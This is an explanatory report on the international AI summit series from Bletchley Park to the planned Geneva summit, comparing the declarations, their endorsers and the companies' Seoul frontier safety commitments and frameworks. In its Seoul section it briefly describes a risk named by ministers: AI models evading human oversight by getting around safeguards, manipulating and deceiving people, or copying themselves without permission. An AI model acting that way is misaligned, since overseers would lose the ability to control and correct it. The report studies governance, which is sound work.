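# International AI Safety Summits and the Durability of US Participation

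## What the AI summits are and how one is organized

The AI summits are a series of intergovernmental meetings on artificial intelligence that began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, England. A different country hosts each one. The United Kingdom, South Korea, France and India have hosted, and Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates are next. Heads of government or ministers attend, along with AI company executives, researchers and civil society groups, and the host invites the governments to endorse a joint text.

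The first summit had a narrow subject, frontier AI. The UK government, in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models at the time, models that met it in 2023 no longer do. People also commonly use the term for systems built on these models.

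The British organizers focused on two dangers. One was misuse, in which someone uses a model to help with a biological or cyber attack or to interfere with critical systems. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions. The organizers wanted an international conversation because models were improving fast, in ways that even their developers found hard to predict, and hostile actors could obtain them. They left bias, misinformation and mass automation to domestic policy and other international bodies.

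| Date | Place | Host | Official name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul and online | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France, with India | AI Action Summit |
| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi | India | AI Impact Summit |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Geneva | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates | Geneva AI Summit |
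| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | Announced as the 2028 AI Summit |

The meetings differ a good deal in size. Seoul was partly virtual, and *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called it a "mini summit", while New Delhi ran for most of a week. The gaps between them have also grown. The first two were about six months apart, and Geneva will come sixteen months after New Delhi.

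### How a country becomes the host

No organization chooses which country hosts a summit. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025), an Oxford-led memo that draws on a workshop with organizers of the earlier summits, describes the selection as ad hoc. In practice, a government volunteers, works out the details with the current host, and announces the result at a summit.

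The UK government (2023) announced at Bletchley that South Korea had agreed to co-host a small virtual meeting within six months and that France had agreed to host the next in-person summit in about a year. Three weeks before the Paris summit opened, nobody had announced who would host after France. Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, could only infer from India's role as co-chair that India might, and India did host the next summit.

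Switzerland's bid to host is the best publicly documented. Albert Rösti, a Swiss minister, expressed interest at the Paris summit in February 2025. That June the cabinet declared its intention to host and told two ministries to start preparing with India, according to the Swiss government's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). By January 2026 it had secured funding, but the final decision was still to be made at the Delhi summit, according to the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In Delhi, President Guy Parmelin told a session of heads of state and ministers that Switzerland was ready, and named the United Arab Emirates as the 2028 host, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Emirates will also co-chair the Geneva summit, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE strengthens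 its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026). India also co-chaired one summit before hosting the next, so this may be becoming a custom, though two cases are too few to establish one.

The Swiss government openly said that it wanted to host the summit to help shape the debate on AI governance, strengthen Switzerland's reputation as a research hub, and emphasize international law and fundamental rights. Hosting is fairly cheap, as the government's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) puts the cost of the main event at around 6 million Swiss francs.

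### Guests, agenda and the changing name

The host decides whom to invite. The United Kingdom invited the European Union and 27 countries, including China. It limited the event to roughly 150 people, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The participants in Seoul were much the same. Velasco and colleagues describe them as identical, but the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists Mexico and New Zealand, which were not on the Bletchley list, among the signatories of the Seoul ministerial statement. France then invited about 90 countries, and India's summit drew tens of thousands of people.

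No rule sets the rank of a delegation, either. Some countries send a head of state and others send a lower-level official. Velasco and colleagues think this difference can cause tension because other governments may read it as a sign of how committed each country is.

Companies attend because they build the models. At Bletchley, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other firms met a smaller group of leaders on the second day. The promises companies make at these meetings are voluntary commitments, which are public but which no court or regulator can enforce as such. Governments make voluntary commitments too.

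The host also chooses the subject, which probably matters more than the guest list. Britain published five objectives two months ahead. Four concerned the risks of frontier AI or work on its safety, and the fifth was to showcase good uses. South Korea and Britain then put innovation and inclusivity beside safety at Seoul. France set up five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety became part of the trust track. *AI Action Summit* (2024), a French paper for other EU governments that the Council of the EU circulated, began its rationale with what AI could do for growth, social development and innovation. India arranged its summit around seven themes, one of which was trustworthiness. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* (2026) lists the others, which include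 skills, energy efficiency, science and wider access to AI resources.

The summits' official names reflect the shift, going from Safety to Action to Impact. Switzerland has dropped the theme word, and one of its officials told ThePrint that the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" suited the country's neutrality (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026).

Velasco and colleagues write that the focus of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities. But there was pressure to broaden the subject from the start. At Bletchley, participants disagreed about which risks should come first, and some raised the position of developing countries, which lack the means to build frontier AI systems but will feel their effects anyway. With ninety countries attending, most of them without a frontier developer, the agenda would probably have widened under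 any host, though it was the host who chose to invite that many.

### How officials negotiate a declaration

A declaration is a joint text with no legal force that the host invites governments to endorse. Officials do most of the writing before any leader arrives. Each host appoints envoys to consult other governments, and heads of government have their own negotiators, called sherpas. Britain's two envoys, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, opened talks with countries and companies about two months before Bletchley. France started earlier with China, whose bureaucracy, Dennis and colleagues explain, needs more notice than most. Presidents Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI governance in May 2024, and the French summit's leadership team, including Anne Bouverot, went to Beijing that November.

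The negotiations are private, but the European Union has to settle its position among its member governments, and that process produces documents. On 2 December 2024, the member governments authorized the European Commission to negotiate the statement for the Paris summit. The Commission showed them drafts and then, on 4 February 2025, the final version, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2025). The governments voted in writing, and by the evening of 6 February all of them had agreed that the Union should endorse the text, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). When the summit opened four days later, leaders could accept or decline the statement but had little room to rewrite it.

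New Delhi followed a similar course. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the date in the text, EU delegates received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It left the number of countries blank and listed the endorsers as A, B and C. Its key sentence on the security of AI systems appears word for word in the adopted declaration that Business Standard quoted.

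A government endorses a declaration simply by agreeing to be listed, and no parliament has to ratify it. Governments were still signing in New Delhi after the leaders had finished talking. *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (Arab News, 2026) reported that India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said on the Friday that more than 70 had signed and that he hoped to pass 80. India delayed the text by a day to collect more names and published it with 86 countries, according to *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (Khaleej Times, 2026). That evening, the public broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) gave a figure of 88, which included international organizations. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91.

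A government that dislikes the text can decline to sign it but cannot stop others from signing. *Paris Summit* (2025), in The Brussels Times, reports that 58 countries signed in Paris and that the United States and the United Kingdom did not. The statement went out anyway. A reluctant government therefore has leverage only before the summit, and only if the host badly wants its signature. Some hosts do, and a host that measures success by the number of signatories has good reason to soften the wording until more governments can accept it.

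### No treaty, no secretariat, no vote

Velasco and colleagues point out that the AI summits began before any institution existed to run them, and that none has been created since. The series has no founding treaty, permanent staff, fixed membership or voting rule. Most international meetings come out of an existing institution. Governments sign a treaty, the treaty sets up a secretariat, and the secretariat convenes the meetings. The annual UN climate conferences came about in this way.

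This looseness let Britain assemble the United States, China and the leading companies without first spending years on a charter. Velasco and colleagues think it also helped attract governments, because each host could shape the event to suit itself. They acknowledge that the personal efforts of British and French leaders may have mattered as much.

This arrangement makes continuity weak. No office keeps the records or checks what became of last year's promises, and each organizing team takes its experience with it when it leaves. At Bletchley, participants discussed several ambitious ideas, such as giving voluntary commitments a legal footing and making developers prove that a model is safe before they release it. They agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France, but nothing bound either host to do so. After the Paris summit, the Brussels think tank EPC complained in *The Paris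 Summit* that the final declaration contained no substantial commitments on safety.

Some work did carry over from one summit to the next. At Bletchley, governments backed a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, with an interim version ready for Seoul and the full one for Paris. At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks in time for the French summit. In both cases, someone other than the host had a task and a deadline. The series' limited continuity seems to come more from such arrangements than from the meetings themselves. Swiss officials evidently see the gap, since they want the Geneva summit to establish "stable and effective processes" for the talks, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026).

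Because the summits have no treaty, they also have no membership from which a country could withdraw. A government can skip a summit or refuse to endorse its declaration, then attend the next one without paying arrears or asking to be readmitted.

### Four levels of participation

Governments can take part in the summits in at least four ways, and they often do one without another, so asking only whether a country takes part is not enough.

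Attendance means sending a delegation of any rank. Endorsement means agreeing to be listed as a supporter of a declaration. Technical participation means supplying staff, tests, data or expert review to the bodies that work between summits. The main one is the network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Implementation means doing at home what a declaration or commitment says.

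China has attended summits without joining everything agreed at or around them. It attended Bletchley and endorsed the declaration there. The next day a smaller group of governments and companies backed a plan for testing new models, and China is not among the governments listed in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Six months later, China took part in the Seoul summit but did not join the declaration. It was also not a member of the network of institutes when Velasco and colleagues listed the members in January 2025. Britain belonged to that network and had founded one of the first institutes, but it did not sign the statement at the later Paris summit.

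Implementation is the hardest of the four to judge. Delegations and lists are public, but one has to trace implementation through a country's laws, budgets and agencies, and even then the summit may not have caused it. Dennis and colleagues regret China's absence from the Seoul declaration, but in the same article they mention China's domestic AI safety initiatives. A government can, for its own reasons, do much of what a declaration calls for without endorsing it. It can also endorse a text that leaves it little to implement.

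Endorsing a declaration also isn't good evidence that a country believes in it. Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI," Khaleej Times reported. The declaration came out the next day and listed the United States among its endorsers.

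## What the four summit declarations say and who endorsed them

The wording of the declarations helps explain why a government that rejects global governance could still endorse one. At Bletchley, governments referred to catastrophic harm, and at Seoul, ministers set themselves a task with a deadline. But by New Delhi, a government could endorse the declaration without taking on any task.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

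The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) centers on a paragraph about frontier AI. The governments wrote that substantial risks could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control", the two dangers the British organizers had picked out. They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and frontier systems making disinformation worse. They accepted that the most significant capabilities could lead to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The word "catastrophic" appears in none of the later texts.

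Although the summit had a narrow agenda, its declaration was fairly broad. Governments also listed human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection as matters that need attention, and they welcomed policies to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. Development was therefore part of the summit series before Paris and New Delhi.

The governments promised to identify the risks they shared and build a common scientific understanding of them. Each would also develop its own risk-based policies, including tests and evaluation metrics, public-sector expertise and more transparency from developers. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They put the main responsibility for safety on the companies building the most powerful systems and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

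The Bletchley Declaration qualifies its commitments heavily. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear a combined five times, including in the central promise to identify, understand "and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. Domestic policies could differ with national circumstances and law. The only date in the text is in the last sentence, where the governments look forward to meeting again in 2024.

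Twenty-eight countries and the European Union originally endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China. The endorsers were Britain and everyone it had invited. New Zealand joined nearly a year later, on 23 October 2024, bringing the total to 29 countries.

### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced two main texts, which people often confuse. They have different endorsers, and the lesser-known one has more content. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reprints both, along with an annex to the leaders' text.

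Leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. It had only eleven parties: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The UK government had listed the same eleven as supporting the plan for safety testing on the second day at Bletchley. The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported the creation of AI safety institutes, but they named no particular danger. In the annex, a statement of intent on safety science, they described what their institutes might do together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring safety incidents and building joint evaluations. The list opens with "these steps may include", so it did not bind any leader to any item.

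Twenty-seven countries and the EU endorsed the Seoul Ministerial Statement a day later. Through its use of thresholds, it goes further on frontier risk than any other text in the series.

A threshold here is the point at which a model's risks would be severe if nobody took precautions. To set one, a government has to name a dangerous ability, find a way to measure it, and decide how much is too much. Suppose officials set the threshold at the ability to guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon. A developer whose model tested above it might still be able to release the model, but would have to show that safeguards bring the risk back down. This is why the ministers repeatedly added the qualification "without appropriate mitigations".

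The ministers named two AI abilities that could pose severe risks. One is meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is evading human oversight, which a model could do by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers recognized this second risk but wanted more empirical data on it, particularly for highly agentic models, which carry out long tasks on their own.

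The ministers also accepted that governments have a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models, and in promoting credible outside evaluation of potentially dangerous models developed on their territory. Their institutes planned to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines. The ministers planned to identify thresholds with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals" for consideration before the summit in France, about nine months later.

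The UK government announced this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, said that countries "will collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The statement is worded more cautiously than the press release. It expresses an ambition to develop proposals for consideration, so the process could stop at any of three stages before anyone sets a threshold. Still, ministers set a date for a specific output, which governments have not done on frontier risk in any other summit text.

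China is not on the list, although MLex (2024), a regulatory news service, reported that it was present at the ministerial meetings. The British announcement gave no reason. China may have objected to the thresholds, but its absence could also have a mundane explanation. Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are missing too, while Mexico and New Zealand are new to the list.

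### Paris, February 2025

The threshold proposals were due by the Paris summit. The summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI contains no thresholds and no reference to the work on them, so the text does not show whether governments prepared any proposals.

The Paris statement sets six priorities: widening access to AI; making it open, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation while avoiding market concentration; steering AI toward good effects on jobs; promoting sustainability "for people and the planet"; and improving the coordination of international governance. The statement also calls for global reflection on many subjects, including human rights law, gender equality, linguistic diversity, consumer protection and intellectual property.

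Some of these goals came with specific projects. Nine countries had founded a platform and incubator for public interest AI to fund and support shared data, models and audits. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use involving the International Energy Agency (IEA), and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. They also reaffirmed their commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel under the United Nations.

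The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains almost nothing on frontier risk and never uses the word "frontier". In it, the governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and note the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they name themselves is to "information integrity", meaning that AI could spread false or misleading material. They do not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI and says this is in line with the earlier summits.

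Published lists differ on who endorsed the declaration. That first release from the French presidency has 73 numbered signatories. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia, and includes non-governmental signatories such as the company Hugging Face, the university Sciences Po and a European consumer organization, as well as the OECD. A shorter French version, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the same 60 names.

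Some sources give higher figures. The website Climate Action counted 63 signatories, 61 of them countries, while CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* counts 61 "countries and regional blocs" together. Most likely, three countries joined after the lists were published, as several did after New Delhi. The final count is therefore probably 61 countries, but the comparisons below use the 58 that are named. China is on every version of the list, and DW (2025) contrasted this with the American and British refusals to sign.

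### New Delhi, February 2026

India's declaration has seven pillars, which it calls chakras. Under each one, governments acknowledged one or more documents or platforms produced during preparations for the summit. The official text is on the website of India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Pillar | What governments acknowledged under it |
|---|---|
| Democratizing AI resources | A charter on spreading access to basic AI resources |
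| Economic growth and social good | A "commons" of successful AI uses for others to copy |
| Secure and trusted AI | A shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of institutions that use AI in research |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge on adoption |
| Human capital | Principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development |
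| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Principles for energy-efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

The governments "take note of" most of these, which is about the weakest response in diplomatic usage because it acknowledges a document without approving it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of well under a thousand words. On security, the governments recognize "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation.

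The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "risk", "safety" or "frontier". One of its sentences seems to echo the Bletchley declaration, though the drafters may not have been working from the earlier text. At Bletchley, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks" was "especially urgent", whereas in New Delhi they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" "remains important". The change in wording is a fair indication of how far the summit series had moved in 27 months.

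The number of endorsers rose after the summit, and news reports differ mainly because they were published at different times or counted organizations as countries. Many journalists, including Bhavsar (2026) in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, gave the first total as 88 countries, but two of the 88 were international organizations, according to India's technology minister in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). At about the same time, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, which is the same total with one organization left out.

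The ministry's list now has 92 entries, made up of 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor countries. Those that joined late endorsed the text India had released on 21 February, with no changes to the wording.

### The texts side by side

| Text | Dangers named | Main promises | Deadline | Follow-up | Endorsers |
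|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Misuse, loss of control, cyber, biotechnology, disinformation; also bias and privacy | Shared science on risks; risk-based policies at home | None, apart from meeting again in 2024 | Future AI safety summits | 28 countries and the EU; later 29 |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | None in particular | Support for safety institutes and joint research | None | The summit in France | 10 countries and the EU |
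| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Chemical and biological weapons; evading human oversight | Proposals for risk thresholds; shared testing guidelines | Before the summit in France | The summit in France; further scientific reports | 27 countries and the EU |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Information integrity | Public interest AI platform; observatories; UN dialogue and panel | None | Four other AI events in 2025 and after | 58 countries on the published list, probably 61 in the end; the EU and the African Union Commission |
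| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | None | None beyond continued cooperation | None | None named | 90 countries, the EU and a UN fund |

The follow-up column may matter as much as the one on dangers. Bletchley and Seoul each ended with governments looking ahead to the next summit in the series. The Paris statement instead lists other events, including a summit in Kigali and the World AI Conference, and omits the summit that India was about to host. The New Delhi Declaration does not refer to the series at all. It does not mention Bletchley, Seoul, Paris or Geneva, so a government official who read only that text would not learn that earlier summits had left any business unfinished.

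Only 18 countries and the EU are on the original Bletchley list, the Seoul ministerial list, the published Paris list and the New Delhi list. New Zealand is a nineteenth if its later endorsement of the Bletchley declaration is counted. The two countries that matter most for frontier AI are not in this group, because China is missing from the Seoul list and the United States from the Paris list. The countries on all four lists are mostly middle powers, such as Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

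### Did hosts buy wider support with weaker content?

Across the four declarations, the number of endorsing countries went from 28 to 27 to 58 to 90, while the passages on frontier risk shrank from a long paragraph to nothing. Each host may have given up substance to collect signatures, but the lists of countries complicate that explanation.

Much of the growth in the number of endorsers in Paris came from how France counted them. Six EU members endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in their own names, and the EU endorsed it as a bloc. In Paris, the EU endorsed as a bloc again, but all 27 members also appeared separately. Without the EU's members, the count rises modestly from 22 countries for both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement to 31 in Paris, then more than doubles to 63 in New Delhi.

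Everyone at Bletchley endorsed the declaration, while about two thirds of the roughly 90 countries invited to Paris endorsed the statement there. If France weakened the content to win support, it gained little. Six of the original Bletchley countries do not appear on the published Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. Britain objected partly because the content was weak. According to CSIS, its spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance.

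The Paris text was weak on frontier risk, but it covered market concentration, gender equality, human rights law and a UN role in governance, each of which some government would rather not endorse. France had replaced one contentious agenda with another rather than watering the text down.

The New Delhi declaration fits the theory much better. It contains nothing on human rights, market concentration or the UN dialogue, and it includes two reassurances about respecting national sovereignty and laws. Of the six countries missing from the Paris list, all but Türkiye returned. Cuba, Iran, Myanmar and Russia also endorsed the declaration, as did Ukraine, Israel and the United States. These governments would probably not all have endorsed a text on AI risk or human rights in February 2026. However, seven countries on the Paris list, including Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand, are missing from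 the New Delhi list, and it seems unlikely that they found the wording too strong.

The Seoul Ministerial Statement is the closest thing to a test of the opposite case, because its text was stronger than the Bletchley Declaration's. Three Bletchley countries, including China, did not endorse it, and two new countries did. If China stayed out because of the passage on thresholds, that was a serious loss, because China is one of the two countries where such thresholds would matter most. But the other 25 Bletchley countries, among them India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, accepted the more specific text six months later. That is decent evidence that a stronger text need not drive most countries away.

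The lists of endorsers do not show why India chose mild language. India had its own reasons to hold a summit about development, and might have written much the same declaration for thirty guests. The declaration's central sentence on security was already in the draft from before the summit, so it was not a concession made in the late effort to win endorsements. It was probably mild from the start both to make endorsement easy and because India cared more about other things. The safest conclusion is that the New Delhi text was weak enough for nearly anyone to endorse, and that this helped, while the Paris numbers give the theory little support.

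### The case for access and development

A good reply to this criticism is that frontier risk is the wrong standard. Most countries have no company that builds frontier models. Their governments have other worries, such as whether their people will be able to use AI, whether it will work in their languages, and whether the gains will all go to a few firms abroad. A summit of ninety or a hundred countries that focused mainly on models from two of them would neglect most participants' concerns.

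In a speech published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few", that most developing nations are "left out in the cold", and that the world must not divide into AI haves and have-nots. Before the New Delhi summit, many people hoped it would find a path for middle powers and keep the benefits of AI from going only to a handful of American and Chinese companies, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

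The Seoul text, in which ministers promised to promote outside evaluation of models "developed in our jurisdictions", gives this reply some support. That promise has little to apply to in Rwanda or Chile. Governments in that position can support work on thresholds, but a declaration about access to computing power or training would affect far more of what they do.

The argument is right about what belongs on the agenda, but it is not a reason to remove frontier risk. The Seoul ministers covered severe risks, innovation and inclusivity in one document. They included passages on sharing benefits fairly and building skills in developing countries without dropping those on weapons. A country without a frontier developer could also be harmed if somebody misused a model to make a pathogen, arguably more so if its health system is weak.

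The New Delhi Declaration also promises little on access, the standard by which its defenders would choose to judge it. The charter on AI resources is voluntary and non-binding, and the declaration specifies no funding, computing power or dates. Fortune described the week as big on investment and thinner on binding commitments. Investment may well do more for access than any declaration would, but investors choose where it goes, and endorsing the New Delhi text gave countries no claim to it. So India did not trade safety promises for similarly strong development promises.

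### Which promises anyone can check

Very little in the four declarations is specific enough for an outsider to check, which would require knowing who will do what, and preferably by when. At Bletchley, for example, governments promised to build risk-based policies suited to their national circumstances, and almost any policy on AI would satisfy that.

Governments kept their promises to meet again, which were easy to check. The promise of shared scientific evidence led to the report on the risks of advanced AI. Governments also made some progress toward the network of safety institutes their leaders wanted, though it is harder for outsiders to tell how much the institutes share.

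Paris did fairly well by this standard, better than its reputation suggests. On the day of the statement, the French government announced a $400 million endowment for Current AI, a foundation for public interest AI. The nine governments that founded the platform in the statement backed the foundation, along with Switzerland. Fatih Birol, the head of the IEA, said the energy observatory would launch on 10 April 2025, Climate Action reported, but that date is not in the declaration. The promise to start a UN dialogue and a scientific panel can also be checked, because the United Nations would have to create them in public. The observatories on jobs had no date and no named owner.

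For the New Delhi declaration, observers can check little beyond whether the platforms and networks exist and whether anyone uses them. Even if they all closed, no government would have broken a commitment, because governments only took note of them.

The promise to produce threshold proposals remains the most important one that anyone could check, and judging by the Paris statement, governments did not keep it. They had set a deadline but had not chosen a lead country or agreed on what form the proposals would take. The companies' promise to publish safety frameworks had the same deadline but was much easier to check, because anyone could see whether each company had a document on its website by February 2025.

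## The safety commitments companies made at the summits

Companies did better than governments at meeting the Seoul deadline. Of the sixteen that had promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, ten had published at least a draft by around the time it opened. A safety framework is a company's own policy for determining whether its models have become dangerous and what to do if they have. Most of the frameworks are vaguer than what the companies promised, and several companies have since loosened theirs. Even so, legislators in California, New York and Brussels have made safety frameworks a matter of law.

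### What the host offers and who keeps the list

A host government can't order foreign companies to make safety commitments, so it has to give them a reason to make them. It can offer a seat at a meeting with heads of government and an announcement in which governments present the company as responsible. At Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the companies' commitments, and Britain's technology department called them "a historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

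A company that signs mostly gains a better reputation, which helps it recruit and deal with regulators. A joint promise is also easier to defend to a board than one made alone, because rivals have agreed to the same thing. Signing carries little risk, since nobody can enforce the promise and a company may change its approach as the science develops if it explains the change publicly.

The UK government keeps the list of signatories. It published the list on 21 May 2024 and added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The commitments don't assign anyone to check whether companies follow them, and nonprofits took on that work.

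Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more companies joined in February 2025, as MLex (2025) reported: Nvidia and the startup Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China.

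Zhipu, a Chinese company now called Z.ai, signed the safety commitments at a summit where China's government did not sign the ministerial statement. So Chinese participation in the summits has not depended entirely on the government signing. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, which build some of China's best-known models, never signed the commitments.

### The Seoul commitments step by step

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs. The first four describe a procedure.

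1. **Assess the risks.** A company examines a model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, and how well the safeguards work.
2. **Set thresholds.** The company decides at what point a severe risk would be intolerable without safeguards, explains how it chose that point, and monitors how close its models are.
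3. **Say what safeguards apply.** These include changes to the model's behavior and security for its weights, the numerical parameters that would let a thief run a copy.
4. **Stop if the safeguards fail.** The company continues only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. In the extreme case, it does not develop or deploy the model at all.

In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving these methods, assign staff and resources to them, be open about how they carry them out, and explain what part outsiders play. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit, but should still share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments, again "as appropriate".

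The fourth step is stricter than anything governments promised in their own texts, but the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the commitments, thresholds were supposed to align with international agreements the company's home government had joined. But the Paris statement set no shared thresholds, so companies were largely left to choose their own.

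### How many companies published, and what

The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories on each component of the promise. Ten had missed at least one component, six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, breaks down the same results into six companies that fully met the commitments, four that partly met them, and six that fell short.

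METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, kept a simpler count of which companies had published any safety policy. Its early 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes ten of the original sixteen companies, counting xAI's draft framework, and Magic from the later group. Nvidia brought the total to twelve of twenty by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

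The number then stopped growing. METR found the same twelve in December 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, lists no published framework from Mistral or Z.ai. None of the three Chinese signatories had published one by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Counts of the missing companies range from six to eight, depending on whether they include IBM and Samsung. IBM summarized its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document seems to meet the Seoul commitments, so eight is the better figure.

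Publishing a framework also fulfills only part of the promise. In the December 2025 edition of its study, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. So fewer than half of the twenty signatories had published the thresholds that the rest of the procedure depends on.

The most detailed assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, who work or have worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management. It scores the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion might be whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention and 25% on one it partly addresses, and "we may consider"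 earns less than "we will".

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% each |
| Nvidia, xAI | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score among the twelve companies is 18%. That is low, but the standard, which the researchers call aspirational, comes from industries that have had decades to learn from accidents. A fairer comparison is with the provisions companies have already written. A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

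The scores warrant some caution. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 came third, although Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score. They also scored what companies wrote in their frameworks, not how the companies acted. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 in July 2025 without publishing the test results its draft framework had led people to expect. Grok 4 also exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds.

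The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on AI, ran a broader assessment in which outside experts graded nine companies using public evidence and survey answers. On safety frameworks, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. The reviewers found that all four had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

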